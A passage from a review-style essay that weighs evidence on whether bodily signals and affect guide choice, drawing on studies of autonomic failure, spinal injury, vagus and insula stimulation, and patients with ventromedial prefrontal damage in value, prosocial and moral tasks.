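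Deck B also complicates the comparison between patients and healthy people. In the full game, healthy players do better than patients with vmPFC damage, and Maia and McClelland's students took about 60% of their cards from the good decks. But part of that success may come from avoiding deck A, whose frequent losses are easy to notice. When Lin and colleagues removed that cue, people with no known brain damage were about as attracted to a deck that lost $25 a card as to one that gained $25. A ranking guided their choices, so they valued the decks in the thin sense. But that ranking depended on how often a deck paid and hardly at all on how much it cost them, even though nothing was known to be wrong with their bodily signals.

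## People whose bodily signals are cut off or altered

People with intact frontal lobes who have lost many of their bodily signals through illness or injury provide a more direct test of whether those signals guide choice than healthy players do. If the signals do guide choice, these people should do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task.

### Pure autonomic failure

In pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age, the autonomic nerves outside the brain and spinal cord degenerate. Heart rate, blood pressure and sweating then change much less than usual in response to a fright or a loss.

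According to *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), people with the disease did as well as healthy people at the gambling task, recognising facial expressions and working out what other people were thinking. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. This test may depend more on a person's own feelings, but the difficulty was not specific to any one emotion, and the finding needs confirmation.

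Like patients with vmPFC damage, these people lack normal autonomic responses, but they still choose well. The missing sweat response is therefore unlikely to be why patients with vmPFC damage choose badly. A more likely reason is that the lesion disrupts something else, such as the updating of learned values.

We can infer less from this result about affect in the sense of conscious feeling. The patients' difficulty in attributing emotions might mean that their own feelings had weakened, and if so, they chose well despite that. But a low score on one test is weak evidence of how strongly someone feels.

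### Spinal cord injury

In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio wrote that even partly blocking signals between body and brain, as a spinal cord injury does, changes a person's state of mind. *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage* (North and O'Carroll, 2001) tested whether such an injury also changes how people choose. The study compared 20 people who had a complete injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck with 20 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. Such an injury paralyses the legs, trunk and much of the arms, and stops the spinal cord from carrying signals from most of the body to the brain.

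The two groups did not differ significantly in which cards they chose or how much money they ended up with. With 20 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.5. The result is therefore evidence against a severe impairment like Elliot's, but the experiment could have missed a mild one.

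North and O'Carroll mention an apparently conflicting result from a 1998 conference abstract, in which Bechara, Tranel and colleagues reported that people with peripheral neuropathy (damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord) chose too many cards from the bad decks. If losing signals from the limbs were enough to cause this, a complete spinal cord injury should have caused it too. The difference might arise because neuropathy can also affect the vagus nerve, or because diabetes, a common cause of neuropathy, can also affect the brain.

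Neither pure autonomic failure nor a spinal cord injury cuts the brain off from the body completely:

| Possible source of bodily markers | Pure autonomic failure | Complete injury at the sixth neck vertebra |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomic changes in the organs | Mostly lost | Partly lost |
| Signals through the spinal cord | Spared | Lost from below the injury |
| Signals through the vagus nerve | Spared, but from organs that respond weakly | Spared |
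| Hormones in the blood | Partly spared | Partly spared |
| Movements of the face | Spared | Spared |
| Years of normal feedback before onset | Yes | Usually |

North and O'Carroll suggest that signals through the vagus nerve and other nerves, or through hormones, may matter at least as much as those that travel up the spinal cord. This would explain their own result, but the vagus nerve does less to explain why people with pure autonomic failure play well, because it can only carry signals about changes that the organs actually undergo. Feedback from tense muscles could help people with pure autonomic failure, but people with a spinal cord injury have lost most of it. If one route explains both results, it is probably the face, hormones or the as-if loop. A player might wince at losing $1,250 and sense the wince, but wincing alone seems less likely to replace everything else the body normally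 contributes.

### Stimulating the vagus nerve

If bodily signals influence choice, strengthening them might improve it. Martin, Denburg and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Vagus Nerve Stimulation on Decision-Making*, tested eight people with epilepsy who had an implanted device that treated it by stimulating the left vagus nerve. Each person played the gambling task once with weak stimulation and once without it, in an order that varied between people, and was not told when the stimulation was on. They made better choices with the stimulation than without it.

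Martin and colleagues call these results preliminary, and eight people are too few to show how large or reliable the effect is. Stimulating a nerve is also different from producing a somatic marker, which has to distinguish deck B from deck D. If the pulses came regardless of which deck the player was considering, they contained no information about which one was bad.

The stimulation could have helped in other ways. *Sorting the mind*, which combines 30 comparisons from experiments that stimulated the vagus nerve through the skin of the ear, finds that stimulation improved mental performance overall. The benefit was fairly clear for learning and mental flexibility, but uncertain for working memory and attention. Someone who learns faster will probably leave the bad decks sooner. *Transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation boosts evidence accumulation during perceptual decision making* (Su, Vanvoorden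 and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit in judgements about moving dots, where the options do not differ as good and bad decks do.

Dopamine is another possible explanation. *A Review of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Disease* describes a study in which long-term stimulation raised dopamine in rats' prefrontal cortex and nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. If dopamine improved the players' choices, this would fit the chemical mechanism Damasio listed separately, but it would fit Rolls's theory equally well.

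Stimulation can also make some people choose less patiently. When researchers stimulated the vagus nerve through the ear in 94 people, those in a less positive mood became more inclined to take a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Vagus nerve stimulation evidently can alter choice, which supports the influence claim, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether people need signals from the vagus nerve to choose well.

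### Drugs that act on the brain

The researchers who tested people with spinal cord injuries also tried to amplify bodily signals with reboxetine. This drug slows the removal of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger the brain releases during arousal. They gave healthy young adults a placebo, 4 mg of reboxetine or 8 mg, and had them play the gambling task two hours later, when the drug was at its strongest. Among the 30 people who finished, the three groups learned to avoid the bad decks equally quickly and won similar amounts.

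In a parallel study, 8 mg impaired long-term memory for emotional material, so the dose was strong enough to have some effect. But the groups had only eight to eleven people each, and the result bears on somatic markers only if more noradrenaline makes bodily signals more effective, as the researchers assumed.

Bechara's group had more success with other drugs. Blocking dopamine and serotonin made people's card choices worse, and stimulating them made the choices better. Stimulating dopamine helped only in the early part of the game, when the researchers thought players were relying on unconscious knowledge, and stimulating serotonin helped only in the later part. But dopamine and serotonin also affect learning and motivation without acting through the body, so these results fit the functional reading of affect at least as well as the bodily one.

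### Choices made during a heartbeat

Bodily signals also change naturally with each heartbeat, about once a second. When the heart contracts (systole), sensors in the large arteries signal the rise in pressure to the brain. These sensors are quieter when the heart relaxes (diastole). Researchers can use this natural experiment to compare the choices people make in each phase without giving them a drug or an implant.

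Queirazza, Carvalheiro and Philiastides (2026), in *Cardiac systole is associated with enhanced go responding*, did this with 29 people who had played a game in a brain scanner. The players saw one of four patterns on each turn and had to learn whether to press a button or hold still. The right response usually won a point with two patterns and usually prevented losing one with the other two.

People pressed more often if the pattern appeared during systole. Queirazza and colleagues then asked whether the heartbeat had changed how much the players valued the possible outcomes or only how ready they were to act. In their model, the strength of the tendency to press is

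Q + b + πV.

Q is the value the player has learned to expect from pressing, and b is a general readiness to press. V is the gain or loss the player associates with the pattern. People tend to act when they expect a reward and freeze when they expect a loss, and π measures the strength of this tendency. If the heartbeat strengthened the emotional pull of gains and losses, π should change with its phase. But in the best-fitting model, only b changed, and it was higher during systole.

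The extra pressing did not help the players, because most of it came with patterns that called for holding still. When holding still would have won a point, people pressed the button 47% of the time during systole and 36% during diastole. In this experiment, a real signal from the body seems to have made people act more without making them better at telling good options from bad.

The statistical evidence is modest, and the researchers sorted the turns by heartbeat only after the experiment, so they can't be sure that the heartbeat caused the difference. Other studies have found that people hold back more easily during systole. Queirazza and colleagues also cite work by Kimura, who found that brain responses to a win were larger when the result appeared during systole, and that people in that phase learned more from pleasant surprises than from unpleasant ones. The heartbeat may therefore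 slightly affect how people learn from rewards, even if it doesn't directly change what they choose.

### Stimulating the insula

The insula receives many of the signals from the internal organs, so interfering with it should interfere with somatic markers. In *Modulating the Interplay Between Impulsivity and Interoception Through HD-tDCS*, Pirone, Gorrino and colleagues (2026) passed a weak current through the scalps of 24 students. They aimed it at the right insula in one session and at the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex in another, and only pretended to stimulate the brain in a third. During each session, the students judged whether a series of tones was in time with their own heartbeat. Afterwards they chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, a task Colombetti had recommended for testing whether markers make people consider the long term.

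The researchers described each student's patience with a standard formula for the present value of a delayed reward, as a fraction of its full value:

SV = 1 ÷ (1 + kD).

D is the delay in days, and k is higher in people who are less patient. The average k was 0.016 at the start of the study and 0.023 after stimulation of the insula. A reward four weeks away would have kept about 69% of its value at the start and 61% after stimulation.

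This looks like what Damasio's hypothesis predicts, but k was not significantly higher after stimulation of the insula than after the pretended stimulation. The students took the sooner reward slightly more often after the pretended stimulation (71% of choices) than after the real one (70%). The first measurement also came before the heartbeat test for everyone, so attending to their heartbeats, or repeating the task, may have made the students less patient.

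The effect on interoception is doubtful as well. During real stimulation of either region, students were less likely to recognise tones that matched their heartbeats. But across all the heartbeat trials they were right only 48% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. When the current was aimed at the cingulate cortex, they also became better at recognising tones that did not match. They may simply have become more inclined to answer that the tones were out of time.

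### Smokers who lost the urge

Damage to the insula has larger effects than these weak currents. In 2007, Naqvi and colleagues studied 69 people who were smokers when they suffered brain damage, 19 of whom had damage to the insula. Thirteen of these 19 quit smoking, and 12 of the 13 did so within a day, found it easy, never started again and felt no further urge to smoke. Another 19 people quit after damage elsewhere in the brain, but only four of them described the same experience. One man with a damaged insula said his "body forgot the urge to smoke".

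The patients described from memory how they had quit smoking, but *The insula in nicotine use disorder* reports similar findings from studies that followed smokers after a stroke. In a group of 156, those with insula damage were more likely to stay off cigarettes for three months and had fewer cravings and withdrawal symptoms than the others.

This is some of the best evidence that a particular kind of human valuing depends on affect. In these patients, the craving, felt as a bodily pull towards a cigarette, disappeared together with the behaviour, which fits both the conscious and the bodily readings. But the affect they lost had not been helping them choose well. Like Joseph, many smokers judge it best to stop but light another cigarette anyway. For them, losing the urge would remove an obstacle to acting on their judgement.

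None of the patients who had lost the urge to smoke said they enjoyed or wanted food less. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that the insula may matter most for pleasures people have to learn, such as smoking, which is unpleasant at first. Another possibility they suggest is that the brain has several ways of sustaining a motive as basic as hunger.

The urge to smoke seems to require a network of brain regions, and damage to the insula is one of several ways to disrupt it. In *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues (2022) examined 129 smokers with brain damage, 34 of whom had quit easily and without craving. The lesions in those 34 were in many different places, often outside the insula, but tended to be in areas with similar connections to the rest of the brain, including connections to the insula.

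### Feelings without an insula

Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, describe a man who had lost the insula on both sides to brain inflammation caused by a herpes virus. They found every aspect of his feelings intact. He should have felt nothing if the insula produced all feelings, which is roughly the role the neuroscientist A. D. Craig gave it.

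Damasio also interviewed a patient with the same kind of damage about his sense of self, and *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* quotes some of the answers. When the interviewer suggested that his mind might be somebody else's, the patient asked when the brain transplant had taken place. A person without a subjective self would not be expected to joke like this, though the joke is better evidence of self-awareness than of bodily feeling.

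Experiments on pain provide more direct evidence. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides. The researchers put the patient's hands in cold water four times. The patient reported pain, grimaced, cried out and pulled away, and showed a normal autonomic response. Warm water had none of these effects, although the patient did not know in advance whether the water would be warm or cold. The combination of reports, expressions and bodily responses makes it unlikely that the patient had merely learned to say "that hurts" without feeling anything.

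One clear case of feeling without a working insula is enough to show that the insula is not necessary for feeling. A defender of Craig's theory could say that a little working tissue survived. They could also say that other regions took over the insula's job in the years after the illness, but this would mean that feeling can exist without an insula, which the theory denies.

Damasio and colleagues conclude that feelings arise first in the brainstem and other regions below the cortex, and that the cortex then represents them again. They think the cortical stage mainly connects feelings with activities such as imagining and making decisions. This could explain why damage to the insula removes the urge to smoke but spares other feelings. The urge has to draw on memories and influence plans, but the pain of cold water doesn't have to do either. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed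 it after the fact, and it can't be used to predict which feelings should survive a given lesion.

These patients still had feelings, but their brainstems could receive signals from the body, so their cases don't show that feeling can occur without the body. *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013) still defined feelings as mental experiences of body states.

### Does the as-if loop explain the results?

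Nearly everyone described here could still have somatic markers through the as-if loop. A woman who develops pure autonomic failure at 55 has felt her stomach tighten over mistakes for decades, so her brain might simulate the tightening now that her body no longer produces it. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* offers a similar defence, suggesting that established ways of behaving, perhaps together with as-if representations, protect people who lose their autonomic responses late in life.

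Behaviour she had already learned can't explain how she plays the card game, because nobody starts the game knowing that deck B is bad. When she loses $1,250, her body barely responds, so her vmPFC has little bodily state to link to deck B. Her brain would have to simulate that state at that moment, using what it learned from earlier losses.

This is possible, but Rolls's objection to the body loop applies here too. A brain that has already registered the loss as bad could lower the value of deck B directly, so a defender needs to show that the simulation does something a lower value could not. Otherwise, the results support affect only on the functional reading, and the body matters only because it once supplied the pattern that the brain now simulates.

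The best evidence for the defence comes from stroke patients. The Iowa group has reported that patients with damage to the right insula or nearby somatosensory cortex choose cards badly, as the as-if loop predicts, although the strokes may also have interrupted connections of the orbitofrontal cortex. The brainstem proposal complicates this prediction, because a defender could now say that the loop ends in the brainstem and not in the somatosensory cortices. But Damasio and colleagues still hold that the cortex connects feelings with decisions, so they should expect a patient without an insula on either side to have normal feelings but choose badly.

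A decisive test would study people who had never had normal bodily feedback, because Damasio thinks the body matters most while a person is growing up. Some inherited disorders damage the autonomic nerves from birth, although they often affect other parts of the nervous system too. Participants would have to learn the value of new options, preferably in a task harder to reason through than the card game. If they chose as well as other people, and the sample were large enough to rule out even a modest impairment, it would be hard to argue that learning to choose requires real bodily states.

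To test the as-if loop itself, researchers would have to say beforehand which regions the loop requires, then briefly disrupt the somatosensory cortices while people chose, leaving the orbitofrontal cortex alone. If choices got worse, that would mean the simulation normally helps people choose. If they stayed the same, the bodily reading of the dependence claim would lose its main defence, at least for choices of that kind. The methods are not yet good enough for this test. Pirone and colleagues note that earlier attempts to stimulate the insula through the scalp gave conflicting results, and that in some of them the current also spread to neighbouring regions.

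## How prefrontal damage changes preferences and motivation

Players of the Iowa Gambling Task have to learn what each deck is worth, so a patient who fails it might still have ordinary preferences between familiar things, such as chocolate bars or paintings. Researchers have therefore given patients with vmPFC damage simpler choices that require no learning. More recent experiments test how hard patients will work, how long they will wait, and whether they will do either for someone else.

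### Choices that go in a circle

Suppose a customer in a cake shop picks almond cake over a brownie, and a brownie over carrot cake. If she has ranked the three, she should also pick almond cake over carrot cake. If she picks the carrot cake, her choices go in a circle. If she always chose this way, a trader could exploit her. She would pay 10p to swap her carrot cake for a brownie, 10p to swap the brownie for almond cake, and another 10p to get the carrot cake back. Valuing in the thin sense is ranking, so she would not value cakes even in that sense.

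In 2007 Fellows and Farah looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by asking patients with vmPFC damage to make simple choices. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012) explain the reasoning in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*. Choosing between chocolate and vanilla involves no risk and depends on which one the person values more at that moment, so if the vmPFC matters to value itself, damage should disturb even such an easy choice. According to Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, the early studies found that patients with vmPFC damage made circular choices more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

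Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, used a test from economics in which people choose between bundles of goods. For example, a shopper has $8 to spend on apples and oranges. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys two apples and three oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys three apples and two oranges. Each bundle costs $8 on the day she buys it but would have cost $7 on the other day, so each day she could have had the other bundle plus an extra piece of fruit. If she likes fruit, no single ranking of the bundles explains both choices. Patients with ventromedial frontal damage made choices between real foods that, like hers, were inconsistent with getting the most value.

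Passing such a test doesn't require a complicated brain. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worm chooses as if it were maximising value. Orderly choices are therefore good evidence of valuing in the thin sense but not of conscious feeling.

### Changing preferences or none?

Counting circular choices can't distinguish a person who has no ranking from one whose ranking keeps changing. The customer in the cake shop, for example, may have gone off almond cake between choices. Yu and colleagues designed an experiment to tell these apart, with 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. Some pairs came up only once, while others came up 15 times each, usually over two sessions on different days.

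Among pairs shown only once, patients with vmPFC damage chose against their own overall ranking 9.9% of the time (about 15 of 155 pairs), compared with 5.7% (about nine pairs) for healthy people. The patients still followed their rankings in most choices, and only four of the 13 were clearly less consistent than the healthy group. Patients with other frontal damage went against their rankings in 9.1% of choices, so this inconsistency may not be specific to vmPFC damage.

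The repeated pairs allowed a better test. If every choice follows some ranking, but the ranking can change from one choice to the next, then the proportions of choices must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

A customer whose preferences form a fixed circle always chooses A over B and B over C, and never A over C. Her total is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so she fails. A customer who chooses A over B and B over C 60% of the time each passes as long as she chooses A over C at least 20% of the time.

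None of the patients with vmPFC damage significantly failed this test in any category, while four healthy people did, mostly with the gambles. Yu and colleagues conclude that the patients' preferences are changeable but still form rankings.

The test has a weakness, because someone who chose by coin toss would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and pass. With the artworks, one patient's choices were not far from random, as they chose the generally preferred picture of each pair only 53% to 73% of the time. But another patient rejected the same artwork in 59 choices out of 60, which clearly shows a preference.

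Yu and colleagues also modelled each choice as a pull towards the person's usual preference, plus random noise. The pull was not significantly weaker in patients with vmPFC damage than in healthy people, but the noise was about a third greater. The patients did not take longer to choose when they went against their usual preference, averaging 4.8 seconds compared with 6.4 seconds for healthy people.

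Damage to the vmPFC therefore does not usually cause hours of indecision like Elliot's, at least when little is at stake. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of lesion studies, also describes the inconsistencies as small and says that patients still decide readily. These findings are evidence against SMH-G, Colombetti's name for the idea that people need somatic markers to choose at all, only if the patients lacked markers, which Yu and colleagues did not test.

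### When value depends on something else

Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, tested 12 patients using artificial objects that had several features. They argue that the vmPFC is particularly important for comparing objects whose value depends on how their features combine. Nina's choice of flatmate might be an everyday example. Charm is usually an advantage and vagueness a small fault, but a flatmate who was both charming and vague had given her a miserable winter.

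Value also depends on a person's current state. For example, a favourite food loses its appeal after a large helping. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* reports an experiment in which patients with vmPFC damage learned which actions brought which foods, then ate one of the foods until they were tired of it. They kept choosing the action that brought that food, although they had learned the actions normally and gave normal ratings of how pleasant the food now was.

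*Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* is unusually informative about affect because it includes patients' ratings of how much they liked the food. If those ratings were accurate, the patients' conscious liking had changed as it should but their choices had not followed, so a missing feeling can't explain the choices. By Rolls's definition, the choices had become habits. The ratings don't show whether the patients' bodily responses to the food were normal.

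### Working for someone else

Elliot's case suggested a loss of drive as well as of judgement. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) measured drive by asking people to squeeze a handle. They tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each turn, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze at 30% to 70% of their full strength and earn between two and ten. The credits, which were worth real money, went to the participant on half of the turns and to a stranger on the other half. Participants had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from behind a door. The stranger was really a member of the research team, but no participant reported suspecting this.

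Patients with vmPFC damage worked for themselves about as readily as healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere did. But their odds of choosing to work for a stranger were about a third of healthy people's and about a quarter of the other patients'. Overall, they earned the stranger 27% fewer credits than healthy people did. The odds estimates are imprecise, and both differences only just reached statistical significance, but several other measures showed the same pattern.

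One of these measures came from a model in which effort reduces the value of a reward:

value = reward − K × effort².

A higher K means that effort reduces a reward's value more. K was about twice as high in the patients with vmPFC damage as in patients with damage elsewhere when the reward was for the stranger, but practically the same in both groups when the reward was for themselves.

These patients also followed through less often. After agreeing to work, they squeezed hard enough 95% of the time for themselves but only 87% of the time for the stranger. Healthy people did so about 97% of the time for both. The patients were evidently strong enough, so on some turns they chose to help and then didn't try hard enough. Joseph had a similar gap between his choices and his actions, but his was much larger.

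The effect also depended on where in the vmPFC the damage was. Damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to help, while damage further to the side was associated with more willingness than damage elsewhere in the vmPFC.

Unlike Elliot, most of these patients had suffered bleeding around the brain, and their lesions were far smaller than his, averaging about 3 cubic centimetres. They scored no higher than the other groups on an apathy questionnaire. This makes the specific loss of effort for a stranger more striking, but the results may understate the effects of larger lesions.

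### Learning what helps someone else

In the squeezing task, the screen displayed every reward. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested whether patients could also learn which choices would earn rewards for themselves or someone else. They compared 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Players chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. Depending on the round, the points became money for the player, money for a stranger, or nothing.

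Patients with vmPFC damage had 22% lower odds of choosing the better symbol when playing for the stranger than when the points were worthless. Neither comparison group showed a significant difference between these conditions. The patients chose the better symbol 57% of the time when playing for the stranger, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Gueguen and colleagues described the learning with a standard rule:

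new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate).

Suppose a player expects 50 points from a symbol and wins 100. With a learning rate (α) of 0.2, the new estimate is 50 + 0.2 × (100 − 50) = 60. The patients' learning rate was lower after good results for the stranger than in rounds where nobody benefited, and higher after disappointing results for the stranger than after disappointing results for themselves. So they learned too little from evidence that a symbol was helping the stranger, and more than usual from evidence that it wasn't.

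The damage also affected how the patients learned to earn rewards for themselves. Both comparison groups did better when playing for their own money than for worthless points, but the patients did about equally well in both conditions. Their motivation to earn money for themselves had seemed normal in the squeezing task, perhaps because they could see what each choice would bring. In the learning task, they had to learn the value of each choice from experience.

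These results do not independently confirm those from the squeezing task. Both teams recruited patients from the same database of 453 people, and the patient groups have identical age ranges, so many of the same patients probably took part in both studies.

### Waiting, and being influenced by others

Damage to the vmPFC might also make delayed rewards less attractive. SMH-S predicts this if the damage removes the markers that make people consider the long term. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. They tested 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC and the area above it, along with 17 people with damage elsewhere and 71 healthy people.

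People with medial prefrontal damage were more impatient than healthy people, but so were people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and the two patient groups did not differ. Group membership accounted for about 10% of the variation in impatience. When Su and colleagues mapped the lesions, they linked impatience to damage in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a region below the cortex involved in reward. But some patients with an intact vmPFC were also impatient, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that this region in particular makes people care about the future.

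The participants then learned to predict the choices of two other people, one more patient than themselves and one less, before making their own choices again. People with medial prefrontal damage moved further towards the impatient person's preferences than healthy people did, and were more open to influence overall than patients with damage elsewhere. The effect was linked to damage in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, not the vmPFC. Most of Elliot's damage was lower down, so the effect probably doesn't explain his disastrous business partnership.

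### Sticking to a goal

Caring about something for months or years also means continuing with it when something else looks attractive. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), participants were tested on this with a fishing game. They filled a net with octopus, crab or fish, a little on each turn, and earned a reward only when the net was full. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched from crab to fish lost all the crab. The amounts on offer changed over time, and sometimes switching was clearly better.

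Healthy people persisted too long, and more so as the net filled. Among 23 patients with brain damage, those with damage to one part of the vmPFC persisted less. They filled a net in about 0.8 fewer turns than the other patients, and were no slower than healthy people of the same age. But this result comes from only five patients, and Holton and colleagues used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction.

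In the gambling task, by contrast, similar patients kept returning to bad decks. That task required them to remember past losses and revise their expectations, whereas the fishing game showed players all the offers. Patients might be slow to revise a learned value and also less attached to a goal they have chosen. Holton and colleagues think the vmPFC keeps attention on the current goal, so damage to it leaves the alternatives as attractive as before. That helped patients in the fishing game, which rewarded switching, but in a career or a marriage it might look more like Gage's habit of dropping his plans.

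### Unwilling or unable to empathise?

Patients who do less for a stranger may not want to consider other people's feelings, or may be bad at recognising and sharing them. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility with 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. On each of 40 turns, participants chose between two decks before seeing a picture of a child refugee. If they chose one deck, they were asked to write about the child's feelings, and if they chose the other, about the child's appearance.

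Patients with vmPFC damage chose the feelings deck 47% of the time, patients with other damage 44% and healthy people 37%. In a second version, participants chose whether to judge their own reaction to a picture or another person's. The three groups chose the other person's reaction 33%, 33% and 31% of the time. Differences between the groups accounted for about 4% of the variation in the first version and almost none in the second.

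These figures show no sign that the patients avoid empathy, although the groups were too small to detect anything but a large difference. Scheffer and colleagues did not test how well these patients could empathise. The evidence that they might be unable to empathise comes from earlier studies, in which other patients with vmPFC damage had trouble recognising emotions in faces and voices.

Healthy people found it harder to write about the child's feelings than about the child's appearance, but the patients reported no clear difference, perhaps because they were less affected by what they wrote. Writing a sentence about a child's feelings also takes much less effort than squeezing a handle for a stranger, so a person could be willing to write the sentence but reluctant to squeeze the handle.

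### What the damage removes

Most patients with vmPFC damage still rank things in an orderly way, work for their own rewards and work more for larger ones, so the damage does not altogether remove the ability to value things.

It is less clear that the damage makes values unstable. Yu and colleagues found noisier choices, but the squeezing, learning and fishing experiments found no significant increase in randomness. Su and colleagues found that people with medial prefrontal damage were no less certain of their preferences than healthy people. The tasks may explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues deliberately offered options close in value, where a small error can reverse a choice. The same error would rarely matter in a choice between one credit and ten. If so, the damage makes values somewhat less precise, which mainly affects close decisions.

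The clearest effect is that benefits to other people motivate patients less to act or learn. The evidence that future rewards also motivate them less is much weaker, because damage elsewhere had a similar effect. In the terms used earlier, patients mostly still value things in the thin sense, but one part of valuing in the fuller sense, being moved by how things go for other people, is weaker.

Whether a loss of affect causes any of this is a separate question, and most of the experiments did little to answer it:

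| Study | What it measured of affect | Result in patients with vmPFC damage |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Nothing | – |
| *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* | Ratings of how pleasant a food was | Normal |
| Lockwood and colleagues | Questionnaires on apathy and depression | No difference from the other groups |
| Gueguen and colleagues | Questionnaires on empathy, apathy and depression | No difference in empathy or apathy from the other groups |
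| Su and colleagues | Questionnaires on apathy and depression | No difference from patients with damage elsewhere |
| Scheffer and colleagues | Ratings of how unpleasant and effortful empathy was | Writing about feelings seemed no harder than describing appearance |

People answer questionnaires about apathy or empathy by describing what they are generally like, so their answers are weak evidence of what they felt while deciding whether to squeeze for a stranger. None of the experiments on effort, learning, waiting or empathy reports a bodily response while people were choosing. The experiments show that the vmPFC matters for acting on behalf of other people, but they don't show that feeling matters for it.

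A loss of affect could still explain why Lockwood's patients did less to help a stranger. Scheffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients with vmPFC damage had weaker bodily responses to pictures of people in pain. If Lockwood's patients were also less affected by other people, they would have had less reason to squeeze. But the damage could equally have lowered the value their brains gave to a stranger's reward without involving any bodily signal. Recording patients' skin conductance during the squeezing task and asking how they felt when the stranger won or lost would show whether those who felt or responded least also helped least.

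## How prefrontal damage changes moral judgement

The experiments on effort and learning measured what patients with vmPFC damage did for other people. Researchers have also studied what such patients think is right. Elliot gave ordinary answers in his moral interview, but his score depended mainly on the reasons he gave. Later experiments examined patients' verdicts, some of which were unusual.

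### One life against several

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 people with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. All six patients had weak skin conductance responses to emotional pictures. A psychologist who did not know the hypothesis used interviews and relatives' reports to rate the patients' empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and judged all three severely impaired in five of the six.

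Participants read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take a certain action to achieve an end. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway railway wagon away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas that involved more direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the wagon. A separate group of healthy people rated the personal actions as much more emotional than the impersonal ones, with scores of 5.9 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale.

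The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios much as the comparison groups did, but said yes more often to the personal ones. Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal dilemmas by how much the comparison groups agreed. In eight "low-conflict" cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, almost everyone in the comparison groups said no, as did every patient. In the other 13, "high-conflict" cases such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with other brain damage. If a healthy person had a 50% chance of saying yes, odds 4.7 times higher would give a patient about an 82% chance. These estimates are rough because there were only six patients, but in all 13 cases a larger share of patients than of either comparison group said yes.

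Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on two learned rules, one against harming people and another in favour of saving as many as possible. Only the first applies to abandoning a baby for convenience, so the patients gave the usual answer. Both apply to smothering a baby to save others, but healthy people are also horrified by the act, which leads many of them to refuse. If this is right, normal moral judgement depends on affect only in a narrow group of cases.

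*Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people and found a similar pattern. The patients were also quicker to approve of personal violations, as one would expect if they felt less reluctance.

### What the dilemmas measure

Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, doubted that these answers were utilitarian, that is, aimed at the greatest total welfare. They asked five moral philosophers to classify the scenarios. The philosophers thought that only eight of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas clearly offered a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option, and that two of the low-conflict dilemmas did too.

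In their reply, Koenigs and colleagues reanalysed their results using the philosophers' classification. In the 15 dilemmas with a utilitarian option, the patients chose it 71% of the time, healthy people 51% and people with other brain damage 49%. In nine dilemmas that set self-interest against duty, the patients approved the selfish action only 6% of the time, which did not differ significantly from healthy people (2%) or people with other brain damage (10%). These results answer the objection about classification and show that the patients did not approve of harm in general.

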